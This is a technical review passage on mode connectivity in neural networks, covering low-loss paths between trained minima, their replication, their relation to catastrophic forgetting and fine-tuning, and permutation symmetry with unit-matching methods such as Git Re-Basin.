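Draxler and colleagues found ten minima for each network design by training on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The designs ranged from simple networks with one convolutional layer to ResNets and DenseNets, deep networks with extra connections that bypass some layers. The table gives some of the averages. For comparison, an untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100.

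| Network | Images | Training loss at the minima | Highest training loss on the path | Test error at the minima | Highest test error on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 12 channels | CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |
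| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 23.7% | 24.6% |

The phrase "essentially no barriers" seems fair for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, where the loss doubles along the path between minima but remains tiny compared with the untrained loss of 2.3. It seems somewhat overstated for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100. The peak loss there, 0.298, is only about 6% of the untrained loss, but it is seven times the loss at the minima. A normal training run gets below 0.298 only after about half of its passes through the data, so in that sense crossing from one minimum to another undoes about half of the training.

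Draxler and colleagues report that barriers shrink as networks get wider and deeper, and are higher on the harder data set. One exception is ResNet-56, which had higher barriers than the shallower ResNet-44 on both data sets. We can't tell whether the landscape or the search is responsible, because each measured barrier is only an upper bound and the search may have missed a lower path.

Garipov and colleagues found the same thing independently with a simpler method. They described the whole path with a single adjustable point C. One version was a pair of straight segments that met at C, and the other was a smooth curve:

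(1 − t)²A + 2t(1 − t)C + t²B

At each step, their program picked a random position on the path, computed the gradient of the loss there, and moved C to lower that loss. Between the two VGG-16 networks, the training loss on the smooth curve never exceeded its value at the end points, 0.04, and the test error stayed at about 7%. For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, the training loss was 0.08 at the end points and peaked at 5.53 on the straight line and 0.098 on the curve. On CIFAR-10, the smooth curves were only 1.3 to 2.1 times as long as the straight line.

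This method lowers the average loss along the path rather than the peak, so parts of the path can still have high loss. For a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the test error reached 10.4% on the path with one bend, compared with 4.8% on the smooth curve and 4.6% at the end points. The paths are also not unique. Two searches between the same pair of VGG-16 networks found paths whose bends were 29.6 units apart, while the networks themselves were only 50 units apart.

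### Different functions on one path

The evidence is against A and B computing the same function, which makes the low-loss paths between them more surprising. When Draxler and colleagues compared the test images that two of their ResNets or DenseNets got wrong, the two sets overlapped by at most 70%. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of 50 networks from a path between two ResNet-164 networks. The error was 21.0%, compared with 22.0% when they averaged only the two end points and 21.0% for three independently trained networks. The networks on the path must therefore make different mistakes from those at its ends. Mode connectivity does not by itself support the claim that all minima are the same function up to symmetry.

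We also have to rule out a trivial kind of path. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. If such a network doesn't use a common rescaling step called batch normalisation, we can multiply all its weights by a small positive number t and adjust the other parameters so that every output shrinks by the same factor. The largest output is still the largest, so the predicted labels stay the same. We could therefore scale A down almost to zero and then scale B up from near zero, with hardly any change in accuracy until the switch. Garipov and colleagues describe this construction and point out that the training loss rises substantially along it, unlike on the paths they found. Steady accuracy along a path is thus weak evidence of connectivity, and the loss matters more.

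All these networks differed in their random starting points as well as in their batch order. Networks that differ only in batch order are probably no harder to join. However, each of these paths has low loss only in the landscape of one fixed training set, and new data change the landscape.

### How a spare unit opens a path

Draxler and colleagues use XOR, one of the smallest problems that needs a hidden layer, to illustrate why large networks might lack barriers. XOR has two inputs, each on or off, and its output is on when exactly one of them is. A network with two hidden units can compute it if each unit detects a different pattern. Exchanging the two units, along with their weights, gives an equally good minimum elsewhere in the parameter space. But every path between these two minima passes through networks that misclassify at least one input, because neither unit can stop detecting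 its pattern without causing an error.

A third unit, Charlie, removes the barrier. At first its outgoing weight is zero, so nothing it computes affects the output. The exchange then goes as follows:

1. Charlie's incoming weights change until it computes the same thing as Bob.
2. The outgoing weight shifts gradually from Bob to Charlie. Since both compute the same thing, the output does not change.
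3. Bob is now idle, and its incoming weights change until it computes the same thing as Alice.
4. Alice's outgoing weight shifts to Bob in the same way.
5. Alice, now idle, learns Charlie's job and takes over its outgoing weight.

At the end, Alice and Bob have swapped places, Charlie is idle again, and the loss has stayed constant throughout. This example only connects two copies of the same function, but the same method can replace one function with another if the network has enough idle units to build the second function before switching off the first.

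Several theorems make this idea precise. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) proves that a path of ten straight segments joins any two dropout-stable networks, A and B, with little rise in loss. A network is dropout-stable if it still works when a large share of the units in each layer are switched off and the rest are rescaled. The first segment leads from A to its reduced version, the next eight lead to the reduced version of B, and the last restores B. Under a related condition, stability to noise, the path has 13 segments. Researchers can test a trained network for these properties, so the theorem does not depend on an unrealistic network size.

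Other results do require enormous width. In *Low-loss connection of weight vectors*, Anokhin and Yarotsky (2020) cite a 2019 theorem by Nguyen for networks whose first hidden layer has more units than there are training examples. The theorem states that, under some further conditions on the network's design, all the points with a loss below any chosen level form one connected region. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while the layers of ordinary image classifiers have dozens or hundreds of units or channels, so the theorem has little bearing on the networks in the experiments.

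Zhang and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units that fit their training data exactly. They proved that, in a wide enough network, two such solutions can be connected by a path that stays within the limits on weight size that a particular optimiser tends to respect. Each hidden unit has a pattern of on and off across the training examples. If P patterns are possible, units with the same pattern and the same sign of outgoing weight can be merged continuously until at most 2P units are in use. In a network with at least 4P units, at least half are then free to build the other solution. This threshold holds for Muon, a recent optimiser for large models. For AdamW, which is more common, Zhang and colleagues proved that a sufficient width exists, but the argument is more complicated.

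They also constructed a data set for a narrow network, with two hidden units, on which the solutions that suit AdamW and those that suit Muon lie in separate pieces of the zero-loss region. They proved that every path between the two pieces reaches a loss of at least ½, whereas a failed search for a low-loss path would not prove that a barrier exists.

### Better searches since 2018

The 2018 experiments have not held up entirely. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) ran Draxler and colleagues' code four times with its original settings. The highest training loss on the path was between 0.5 and 1.5, compared with about 0.01 at the end points and far above the published 0.032 for ResNet-20. One reason may be that Draxler and colleagues replaced their worst paths before averaging, and they had warned that single searches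 could fail. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that failure was common.

Tian and colleagues also report that, because of a bug in the training script of Garipov and colleagues, the curves in that work joined only minima that were relatively close together. The straight lines between those minima still crossed very high barriers, which the curves avoided. The bug may also affect the results of Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018), if they used the same script. They applied the method to VGG-16 networks trained in different ways, for example with batches of 4,000 images instead of 100, with another optimiser, or with a hundredth of the usual penalty on large weights. In all six comparisons with a standard network, they found a path of high accuracy.

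The newer method of Tian and colleagues moves from A towards B in small steps, mostly one layer at a time, instead of bending a line between them. Each step shifts the chosen layer slightly towards its values in B. This tends to shrink the spread of the weights, because averaging unrelated numbers pulls them towards zero. The method then rescales the layer to its original spread, trains the network for a few steps to bring the loss back down, and rescales again. Starting with the layers nearest the input seems to be essential, since moving all the layers together failed in all but simple networks. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, the loss never rose above 0.006. The method also worked on several newer designs, including a small transformer for images, and its results were nearly the same across pairs of networks.

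Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, extended it to a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, and NanoCLIP, which matches images with captions. The older method of Draxler and colleagues found only a path between two NanoCLIP models on which training loss peaked at 6.69 and accuracy fell to 5%. The new method found a path on which loss peaked at 0.09 and accuracy stayed at or above 95%. Someone who had only the first result might have concluded that a huge barrier separated the models.

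The walk produces a long series of separate networks, so a barrier could lie between two neighbouring ones. Yao and colleagues checked 20 points between each pair of neighbours on the NanoCLIP path and found that the maximum loss rose by less than 5.3%, but they joined only one pair of models of each kind. In the diffusion model, the networks along the path generally produced worse images than those at its ends, although their training loss was about the same. The loss can therefore stay about the same along a path while behaviour that it does not measure well changes.

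*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) applied the walking method to networks trained on addition modulo 97, a simpler task that allowed more repetition. In ten repetitions, the loss on the path stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy stayed above 99.85%. The paper conjectures that all the points below this loss form a single connected region. The ten results are consistent with this, but they are evidence only about the minima that training reaches.

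Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, cite a 2024 study by Sonthalia and colleagues reporting that the solutions of large networks frequently form star domains. This is a stronger form of connectivity, in which one central solution has a low-loss path to every other. If these paths are straight, as the term implies, the central solution could be the bend point for every pair of minima, whereas Garipov and colleagues had to look for a new one each time.

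### Where barriers remain

If the spare-unit argument is right, barriers should return when a network has little spare capacity, and they do. Draxler and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network with three hidden units had high barriers that disappeared when the researchers added more units. Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues, in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021), tested this on a much larger scale. They trained thousands of networks, mostly versions of ResNet-18 of different widths, and looked for curved paths between them. Barriers remained between narrow networks, and grew higher when the researchers gave some training images wrong labels, which a network can only memorise one by one. With more training images, networks had to be wider to stay connected.

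Whether minima are connected may therefore depend less on a network's size than on its size relative to what it has to fit. This is also consistent with the higher barriers that Draxler and colleagues found on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10.

The optimiser matters as well, because it determines which minima a network reaches. Yu and Morozov compared stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary method with small random batches, with a quasi-Newton method, which uses all the data at every step and estimates the curvature of the loss to choose its direction. They trained four kinds of small network on images of handwritten digits, 75 times with each optimiser, and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. Then they searched for paths between 300 random pairs. Each path was a straight line plus ten sine waves,

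(1 − t)A + tB + b₁ sin(πt) + b₂ sin(2πt) + … + b₁₀ sin(10πt)

in which the search adjusted the coefficients b to lower the total loss along the path. The sine terms vanish at t = 0 and t = 1, so the ends stay in place.

In three of the four kinds of network, paths between solutions from gradient descent had lower peaks than paths between solutions from the quasi-Newton method. The exception was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. In the same three kinds of network, the quasi-Newton method reached lower training loss but fitted chance features of the training images that did not carry over to new ones. Because its paths started at lower loss and still reached higher peaks, the barriers differed even more than the peaks. These networks had tens of thousands of parameters, and larger ones might behave differently. Still, "the minima of a network" usually means the minima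 that one training method finds, and the result suggests that others may be more isolated.

### Measurements on language models

Garipov and colleagues included a small recurrent language model, a type common before transformers. Its perplexity on new text (roughly, the number of equally likely options for the next word under the model's predictions) was 79 at the end points, 616 at the worst point of the straight line and 84 at the worst point of the curve. In terms of loss, the barrier was about 2.05 along the line and 0.06 along the curve.

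The early evidence was less favourable for transformers, the design behind current language models. Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues trained six-layer transformers to translate German into English and still found barriers at a width of 512, which they considered reasonably large. They suggest that this width is still too narrow for the task. Given the NanoCLIP comparison, it is also possible that a better search would have found a lower path.

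Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed recent measurements. They trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 30 million parameters, on five collections of text, using nearly a billion tokens for each model. Before connecting two models, they rearranged one to match the other as closely as possible without changing its outputs, for example by reordering its hidden units. The barrier on the straight line between the models was still between 0.18 and 0.45, depending on the text and the optimiser. A path with a single bend reduced it to between 0.01 and 0.06. A barrier of 0.45 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about 36%, and a barrier of 0.06 means that it falls by about 6%.

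A path of low loss could also connect a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon. In a slightly larger version of GPT-2, the loss was 3.51 at the AdamW end and 3.48 at the Muon end, and it did not exceed 3.55 at any of the five points in between that Zhang and colleagues list. Along the path, the statistical pattern of the weights changed smoothly from one typical of AdamW to one typical of Muon. Unlike the network with two hidden units, wide networks can evidently be connected even when their optimisers tend to reach different solutions.

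The rearranged copy of B computes the same function as B but lies elsewhere in parameter space, and these experiments do not include a path from one to the other. They show that a low-loss path joins two functions, a slightly weaker result than a path between the two points where training stopped. The same limitation applies to *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026), which resolved such symmetries more thoroughly and found only small barriers on straight lines between models with billions of parameters.

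The evidence for curved paths between language models left unmodified after training is therefore still limited, and the results on image classifiers may not carry over. Language models train on very large amounts of varied text, and Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues found that more data made it harder for a network of a given size to stay connected. On the other hand, Li and Shen found small barriers in much larger models even along straight paths, so high barriers on the best curved paths seem unlikely.

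## Whether missing barriers explain quick late effects

If low-loss paths connect the minima of large networks, it is tempting to think that this is why a little late data can change a network so much. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. The low-loss solutions of a large network form one connected region.
2. The solutions in this region behave differently from one another.
3. No barrier separates them, so nothing holds a network at the solution it has reached.
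4. A little late data can therefore move the network to a different solution.

The first two steps are probably close to the truth for many networks. The claim that nothing holds the network in place is weaker, because it relies on the absence of barriers in the loss on the old data, and late data define a different loss.

### Whether good solutions form one region

*Race Along Rashomon Ridge*, a 2022 post from a training programme for AI alignment researchers, examines whether a path of optimal networks always connects two optimal networks. The title refers to the Rashomon effect, which *Position* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes as the existence of many equally good models for the same data. In the post's metaphor, good networks are mountain tops and a low-loss path between them is a ridge. Its hypothesis is that small networks have many separate ridges, while a sufficiently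 overparameterised network, one with far more parameters than it needs to fit its data, has only one.

One commenter answered that this is false without further assumptions. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and fits its data exactly when ab = 1. Then (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both optimal, but every continuous path between them passes through a point where a = 0, so ab = 0 there. Similarly, if a network has two hidden units that compute different functions, no path of optimal networks connects it to the copy in which those units are swapped.

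One reply was that a third hidden unit would be enough to connect the two copies, much as in the XOR example. A spare pair of parameters also fixes the simpler case, where the condition becomes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 1. We can shift the product from the first pair to the second, change a₁ from 1 to −1 while b₁ is 0, and shift the product back. But a further comment pointed out that the problem returns if the task needs all three units. The first commenter also doubted that any condition strict enough to guarantee a path would hold for a network that models something as complicated as the real world.

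A 2021 theorem had already settled part of this exchange. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues considered the smallest network that can reach zero loss on a task, and assumed that it has only one solution apart from renumberings of its units. They proved that adding one unit to each hidden layer connects all the renumbered copies of that solution. When a network grows from two hidden units to three, the connected region consists of 12 flat pieces.

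However, all the points in this region compute the same function. Under some further conditions, including unlimited data that cover every possible input, the region contains every zero-loss solution. The solutions are then connected, as the first step of the argument requires, but the second step fails because they all behave identically. Zero-loss solutions can differ only on inputs for which the training data do not determine the answer.

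Experiments on real data leave much of this question unsettled. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained some image classifiers on CIFAR-10 pictures with a small added box, whose position gave away the class, and others on the same pictures without the box. The first group relied on the box and did much worse when its position was random. Curved low-loss paths still connected networks from the two groups, although straight ones did not, even after the hidden units were reordered. So connected networks can work in quite different ways. They also found that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data can fail to remove a network's reliance on such a cue, even though a low-loss path to a better network exists.

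It is also unclear how far theorems about connected solutions apply to language models. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) proves that, in an overparameterised network with n parameters and d training examples, the Hessian at a global minimum has n − d zero eigenvalues, each corresponding to a direction without curvature. A network with a million parameters that exactly fits 50,000 examples would have 950,000 such directions. The largest Pythia model had 12 billion parameters but about 300 billion training tokens, so it does not meet the condition of having more parameters than training examples. For such models, the case for connected solutions depends on measurements.

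Even guaranteed connectivity may have no effect on training. Another commenter on the post described a network made of two complete copies of a model and a switch between them. While the switch selects one copy, the other can change freely without affecting the output, so a path of optimal networks connects any two solutions. But the idle copy has no gradient, so ordinary training proceeds as if it did not exist. In a comment on a follow-up post, *Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge* (Udell, Park and NickyP, 2022), Charlie Steiner similarly argued that unused neurons could turn into an entirely different model that gradually takes over, but that gradient descent would rarely learn such an intermediate state.

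### What holds a network in place

When fine-tuning uses only new data, the old loss no longer contributes to the gradient, so a barrier in the old landscape cannot keep the model from crossing it. Suppose a model has a single parameter x, and its loss on the old data is (x² − 1)², which has minima at 1 and −1 and a barrier of height 1 between them. Let its loss on the new data be ½(x + 1)². If the model starts at x = 1 and trains only on the new data, it crosses the old barrier and reaches −1, because the new loss decreases all the way there. If training also includes the old data, with twice the weight of the new, gradient descent with small steps stops at about x = 0.85, on the original side of the barrier.

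Once the old data are removed from training, the loss on them no longer affects the network's updates, so even high barriers in that loss would not keep the network at its old solution. The absence of barriers can therefore matter only while the old data, or very similar data, remain in training.

Barriers in the new landscape could still matter, but we can infer little about them from a low-loss path for the old data. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* relies on the low-loss region for a full data set lying inside the region for each part of it. A path with low loss on all the data should therefore also have low loss on each part, but a path with low loss on one part may cross high loss on another.

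Even when the data stay the same, a network is not free to wander along a flat path. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, explain why with a loss of the form

½ g(y) x²

where y is the position along the path, x is the distance to one side of it, and g is the curvature across it. On the path itself, x is 0 and so is the loss, whatever the value of y. But random batches keep knocking the network off the path, and wherever x is not 0, the loss also slopes along y, towards smaller g. Averaged over the noise, the push along the path is proportional to

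− T × g′(y) / g(y)

where T is the strength of the noise, which grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size. The network therefore drifts towards places where the valley is wider, and the effect would vanish without noise.

Di Carlo and colleagues then looked for this effect in image classifiers, on paths found with Draxler and colleagues' method. The loss along the paths was often lower than at the ends, but the curvature rose sharply away from the ends. They placed networks at points on a path and trained them, moving them back to the nearest point on the path after every 15 steps. The networks drifted back to the nearer end, even where this slightly raised the loss. The drift was faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates.

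This is good evidence that a minimum can hold a network in place without a barrier in the loss, but the experiment forced the networks to stay near one path. Without that constraint, ordinary training moved them off the path in other directions. Other search methods might also find paths with less curvature. Like a barrier, this effect depends on the data in use, so the curvature of the old loss stops pushing on the network once new data have replaced the old.

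If the old loss is constant in some direction, its slope in that direction is zero, so any movement that way must come from the new data's gradient or from noise. The flatness therefore does not determine which way the network moves or how fast.

### An example with two weights

The linear model from the discussion of conflicting data can illustrate this. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the input numbers, and here it has two weights and inputs with an overlap of 0.6. Example A has the input (1, 0) and the target 1. Example B has the input (0.6, 0.8) and the target −1. The weights start at (0, 0), and the model trains to convergence on A and then on B.

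| Weights | Prediction on A (target 1) | Prediction on B (target −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), at the start | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0), after A | 1 | 0.6 |
| (0.04, −1.28), after B | 0.04 | −1 |
| (1, −2), which fits both | 1 | −1 |

The solutions of A are all the points where the first weight is 1. They form a straight line with no barrier, so the model could move along it from (1, 0) to (1, −2) and learn B without forgetting A. Training on B instead lowers the first weight by 0.6 for every 0.8 it lowers the second, because B's gradient always points along B's input, and the prediction on A drops from 1 to 0.04.

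In linear models with more weights than they need, gradient descent on a new task converges to the solution nearest its starting point, as Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) explain in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* Here the nearest solution of B is 1.6 units from (1, 0), and the solution that fits both examples is 2 units away.

The model can reach that shared solution if A stays in the data. When it trains on both examples together, A's gradient pushes the first weight back whenever it leaves 1, and the weights settle at (1, −2). Alternating between the examples also works, but more slowly. The error on A falls from 0.96 after the first round to 0.35 after the second, and each further round multiplies it by 0.36. The loss on each example is the same function of the weights in all these cases, so whether the model retains or forgets A depends only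 on the schedule.

Evron and colleagues proved that training on one task and then another avoids forgetting for every possible choice of targets only if the angles between the tasks' inputs are all 0 or 90 degrees. In the example, the angle is about 53 degrees. After one pass through two tasks, the worst-case forgetting is proportional to

cos²θ × (1 − cos²θ)

which is largest at 45 degrees. This may seem to contradict the earlier result that forgetting keeps growing as the inputs become more alike. The difference is that Evron and colleagues limit the size of the weights that solve both tasks. If two inputs are nearly identical but have opposite targets, only very large weights can fit both, and their assumption excludes such cases.

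In linear regression, one pass through a specially constructed long sequence of tasks can cause almost complete forgetting, even though a single setting of the weights would solve every task. Linear regression losses are convex, so none of these landscapes contains a barrier. Forgetting can therefore range from none to almost total even without barriers.

Network size also poses a problem for the argument. Larger networks tend to have lower barriers, so if missing barriers caused forgetting, larger networks should forget more. But in the linear model of *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (2022), extra parameters reduce forgetting, and Lesci and colleagues found that traces of training text lasted longer in larger Pythia models. This evidence is not decisive, because larger networks differ from smaller ones in many ways besides their barriers.

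### Networks that learn one task after another

The same geometry appears in real networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020) trained small networks on handwritten digits, rotating the images by a further 22.5 degrees for each new task. They also trained a ResNet on successive groups of CIFAR-100 classes. After the first task, they trained one copy of the network on the second task alone and another on both tasks together.

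The loss on the first task stayed low along the straight line from the original solution to the joint one, but rose along the line from the original solution to the sequential one. The loss on the second task stayed low along the line from the sequential solution to the joint one. The points (1, 0), (1, −2) and (0.04, −1.28) in the two-weight example show the same pattern. After five tasks, the sequential solution was closer to the original one than the joint solution was, yet it showed much more forgetting.

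Mirzadeh and colleagues then designed a training method that keeps the loss low along these straight lines, using one stored example per class from each earlier task. After 20 rotated-digit tasks, its average accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 46.3% for plain sequential training, 69.2% for a standard replay method with the same amount of memory, and 89.8% for training on all the tasks together. Following the low-loss lines evidently helps, but the method needs some of the old data to do so.

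These lines do not always exist. On CIFAR-100, no straight low-loss line connected the first solution to a joint network that started from a different random initialisation. With pairs of different image tasks, the line between the joint and sequential solutions also disappeared when the second task's images had added noise or many of them had random labels.

To explain how much a network forgets, one can look at the curvature of the old loss. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, use the approximation

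forgetting ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ½ λ‖Δ‖²

where Δ is the change in the parameters during the second task, H is the Hessian of the first task's loss at its minimum, and λ is the largest curvature in any direction. In the two-weight example, with half the squared error as the loss, A's curvature is 1 along the first weight and 0 along the second. The movement of −0.96 in the first weight costs ½ × 0.96², or 0.46, and the larger movement in the second weight costs nothing. The upper limit, for a movement of the same length entirely in the curved direction, is 1.28.

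Flat directions in the old landscape therefore protect earlier learning, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from missing barriers. An experiment with scrambled digit images tested training techniques that favour wide minima, such as dropout (switching off random units during training) and smaller batches. Average forgetting, on the experiment's scale, was 1.6 when both tasks used these techniques, 4.8 when only the first did, 12.5 when only the second did, and 19.4 when neither did. The same techniques can also shorten the movement Δ, so curvature may not explain all of the reduction.

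The approximation can fail once the network moves far enough. In the rotated-digit experiments, after longer training on each task, the directions towards the joint and sequential solutions both began with low curvature. Only the sequential network forgot the first task, so the curvature must have changed along the way.

How much a network forgets depends at least as much on the new task as on the old minimum. In *Behavioral experiments for understanding catastrophic forgetting*, Bell and Lawrence (2021) trained small networks to sort striped patterns by the spacing of their stripes. The loss on the first task rose only from 0.076 to 0.079 when later tasks changed just the angle of the stripes, but it rose from 0.087 to 1.412 when they changed the spacing that divided the two categories. This fits the idea that conflicting data cause the most forgetting.

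In another experiment, Bell and Lawrence kept the first task fixed and varied the second, and forgetting still differed widely. The size of the new task's first gradient was a strong predictor of forgetting. They present this as evidence against an explanation based on the old task's curvature, but it counts only against explanations that use curvature alone, because the formula above also contains Δ, which depends on the new task.

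*The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (Bell and Lawrence, 2022) measured the curvature of each old loss in the direction of each new gradient, and used it to choose the order of the tasks. In all four of its settings, networks trained in the order with the largest total curvature forgot less than those trained in the order with the smallest, by between 3.5 and 10.5 percentage points of accuracy. This is surprising because one would expect the least forgetting when the total curvature is small.

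Evron and colleagues constructed task sequences that produce extreme forgetting, and these suggest a possible explanation. The sequences place similar tasks next to each other, so each task moves the weights only slightly towards a solution that fits them all. An order with large differences between neighbouring tasks might avoid this slow progress, though nobody has shown that this happened in the networks.

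### Evidence from larger models

Fine-tuning usually makes a short move from an existing solution, while the curved paths described in the previous section connect networks that were trained separately from the start. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) notes that fine-tuned versions of a language model share a long training history and differ only by the last update, which makes a straight low-loss line between them more likely but does not guarantee one. To explain a quick late change, we need to know what happens close to the old solution, and it hardly matters whether a long curved path leads to a distant minimum.

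Close to the old solution, the details of the training updates seem to matter a great deal. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced forgetting in language models to the output embeddings of tokens that are missing from the new data. An output embedding is the set of weights that turns the model's internal state into a score for one possible next token. Each training step lowers the scores of tokens other than the correct one, and no step raises the score of a token that never appears in the new data.

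A small change to the optimiser removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven settings, with models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and the models learned the new data just as well. Changing the optimiser does not change the old and new losses as functions of the parameters, so the connectivity of their minima cannot explain the difference. Editing the affected embeddings after training recovered less than 5% of what the models had lost, so the intervention had to happen during training.

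*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that restricting training updates to a chosen subspace leads to much less forgetting without slowing learning on the new task. As in the two-weight example, it was possible to learn the new data while keeping more of the old, but ordinary training did not do so.

A network can also lose a skill while keeping most of what supports it. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) trained an image classifier on ten groups of classes in turn, with no protection against forgetting. When the final classification layer was reset, the rest of the network was still suitable for the first group. A sharp drop in performance may therefore require only a modest change near the output, which would help explain why it can happen so quickly.

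### The version that survives

The argument works better when restricted to behaviour that the old data leave open. Suppose the two-weight model has learned A and is at (1, 0), and then trains on an example C with input (0, 1) and target −2. The gradient on C points along A's line of solutions, so the weights move straight to (1, −2). The prediction on C changes from 0 to −2 while the prediction on A stays at 1, whether or not A remains in the data. If a barrier had crossed the line, continued training on A could have blocked the change.

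A connected low-loss region can explain why late data can change some behaviour without raising the loss on the old data, even while training on the old data continues. This requires the new gradient to point mostly along directions in which the old loss is flat, or continued training on the old data to correct any rise in that loss. The speed of the change still depends on the size of the gradient and the learning rate.

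The pronoun experiment by Biderman and colleagues comes fairly close to this case, because only the pronouns changed and most of the old loss still applied. One could test for a barrier by measuring the loss on the original text along the straight line between the two versions of a model. By contrast, the data that quickly removed Llama 2's safety training conflict with the old data, so the new gradient would push the model away from its old behaviour whether or not the old landscape had barriers.

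## Whether all minima are the same function up to symmetry

A low-loss path between two minima shows that they are connected, but not how much the two networks differ. Independent training runs might all learn the same function, with parameters that look unrelated only because the same hidden units appear in a different order. Training order could then change where a network ends up in parameter space without changing what the network does.

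### How a barrier can separate a function from itself

Suppose a network has one input, two hidden ReLU units and one output. The first unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, so it adds x to the output when x is positive and nothing otherwise. The second unit's weights are both −1, so it adds x when x is negative. Together they compute f(x) = x. If we swap the two units, along with their weights, the output stays the same, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

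In parameter space, however, the two versions are far apart. The original is the point (1, 1, −1, −1) and the swapped copy is (−1, −1, 1, 1). Their average is (0, 0, 0, 0), a network whose output is 0 for every input. At a fraction t of the way along the straight line, the network computes

(1 − 2t)² x

For the inputs 1 and −1, the mean squared error is 0 at both ends, 0.56 a quarter of the way along, and 1 at the midpoint.

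A layer with h units has h! possible orders. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculate in *Git Re-Basin* that a network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent versions. The starting weights of all the units in a layer are drawn from the same distribution, so training is equally likely to produce any of these orders. Two runs that learned exactly the same function would almost certainly end with their units in different orders, so we should expect a high loss barrier on the straight line between their weights. Such barriers are therefore weak evidence that the networks differ in any way that matters.

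ReLU networks also have a rescaling symmetry, since doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged. This symmetry matters less in practice because gradient descent tends to settle on one balance between the two sets of weights.

### The conjecture and its first tests

In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that permutation symmetry accounts for essentially all the loss barriers on straight lines between trained networks. If we reorder each network's hidden units suitably, most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent should lie in a single basin. The formal version applies only to networks above some unspecified width. Entezari and colleagues called the conjecture bold and tried to refute it.

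A network of realistic size has too many possible neuron orderings to try them all, so the search used simulated annealing, which makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. This removed the loss barrier between networks with one hidden layer trained on handwritten digits, but it made little difference for deep networks such as VGG-16 and ResNet-18.

They also tested the conjecture indirectly by making copies of one trained network with the units in random orders and measuring the barriers between the copies. Across more than 3,000 networks, these barriers were about as high as those between independently trained networks, and they changed in the same way with width and depth. But Ainsworth and colleagues object that the same pattern would appear if training produced many different functions, with barriers between copies of the same function as well as between different functions.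 This objection seems right, so the test is consistent with the conjecture but adds little support.

Entezari and colleagues also proved a theorem about networks with one hidden layer before any training. If the layer has h units and the input has d numbers, there is an order for which the network part of the way along the line gives nearly the weighted average of the two networks' outputs. The error shrinks at least as fast as

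h^(−1/(2d + 4))

apart from logarithmic factors. This guarantee is extremely weak for realistic inputs. A digit image has 784 pixels, so halving the limit would take a layer 2¹⁵⁷² times as wide, although the true error may shrink much faster. The theorem is also not about networks that compute the same function. Two untrained networks with independent random weights generally give different outputs, and the line between them can still be free of barriers.

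### Matching the units of two networks

Ainsworth and colleagues made the conjecture much easier to test with three methods that quickly find good orders for a network's units. Each method reorders the units of one network to resemble those of another.

The first method, activation matching, runs both networks on the training data, records how strongly each hidden unit responds to each example, and pairs units with similar responses. Pairing the units in each layer is a separate assignment problem, like allocating workers to jobs, which fast algorithms can solve exactly.

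Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the order of B's units that brings B's parameters as close as possible to A's. The layers now depend on one another, because reordering one layer also rearranges the weights that lead into the next. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best order is NP-hard when there are two or more hidden layers, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. Their algorithm improves one layer at a time instead:

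1. Start with B's units in their original order.
2. Choose a hidden layer and hold the order of all the others fixed.
3. Score every possible pair of one unit from A and one from B. The score is the product of their incoming weights, summed over all inputs, plus the same sum for their outgoing weights.
4. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, and reorder B's layer to match.
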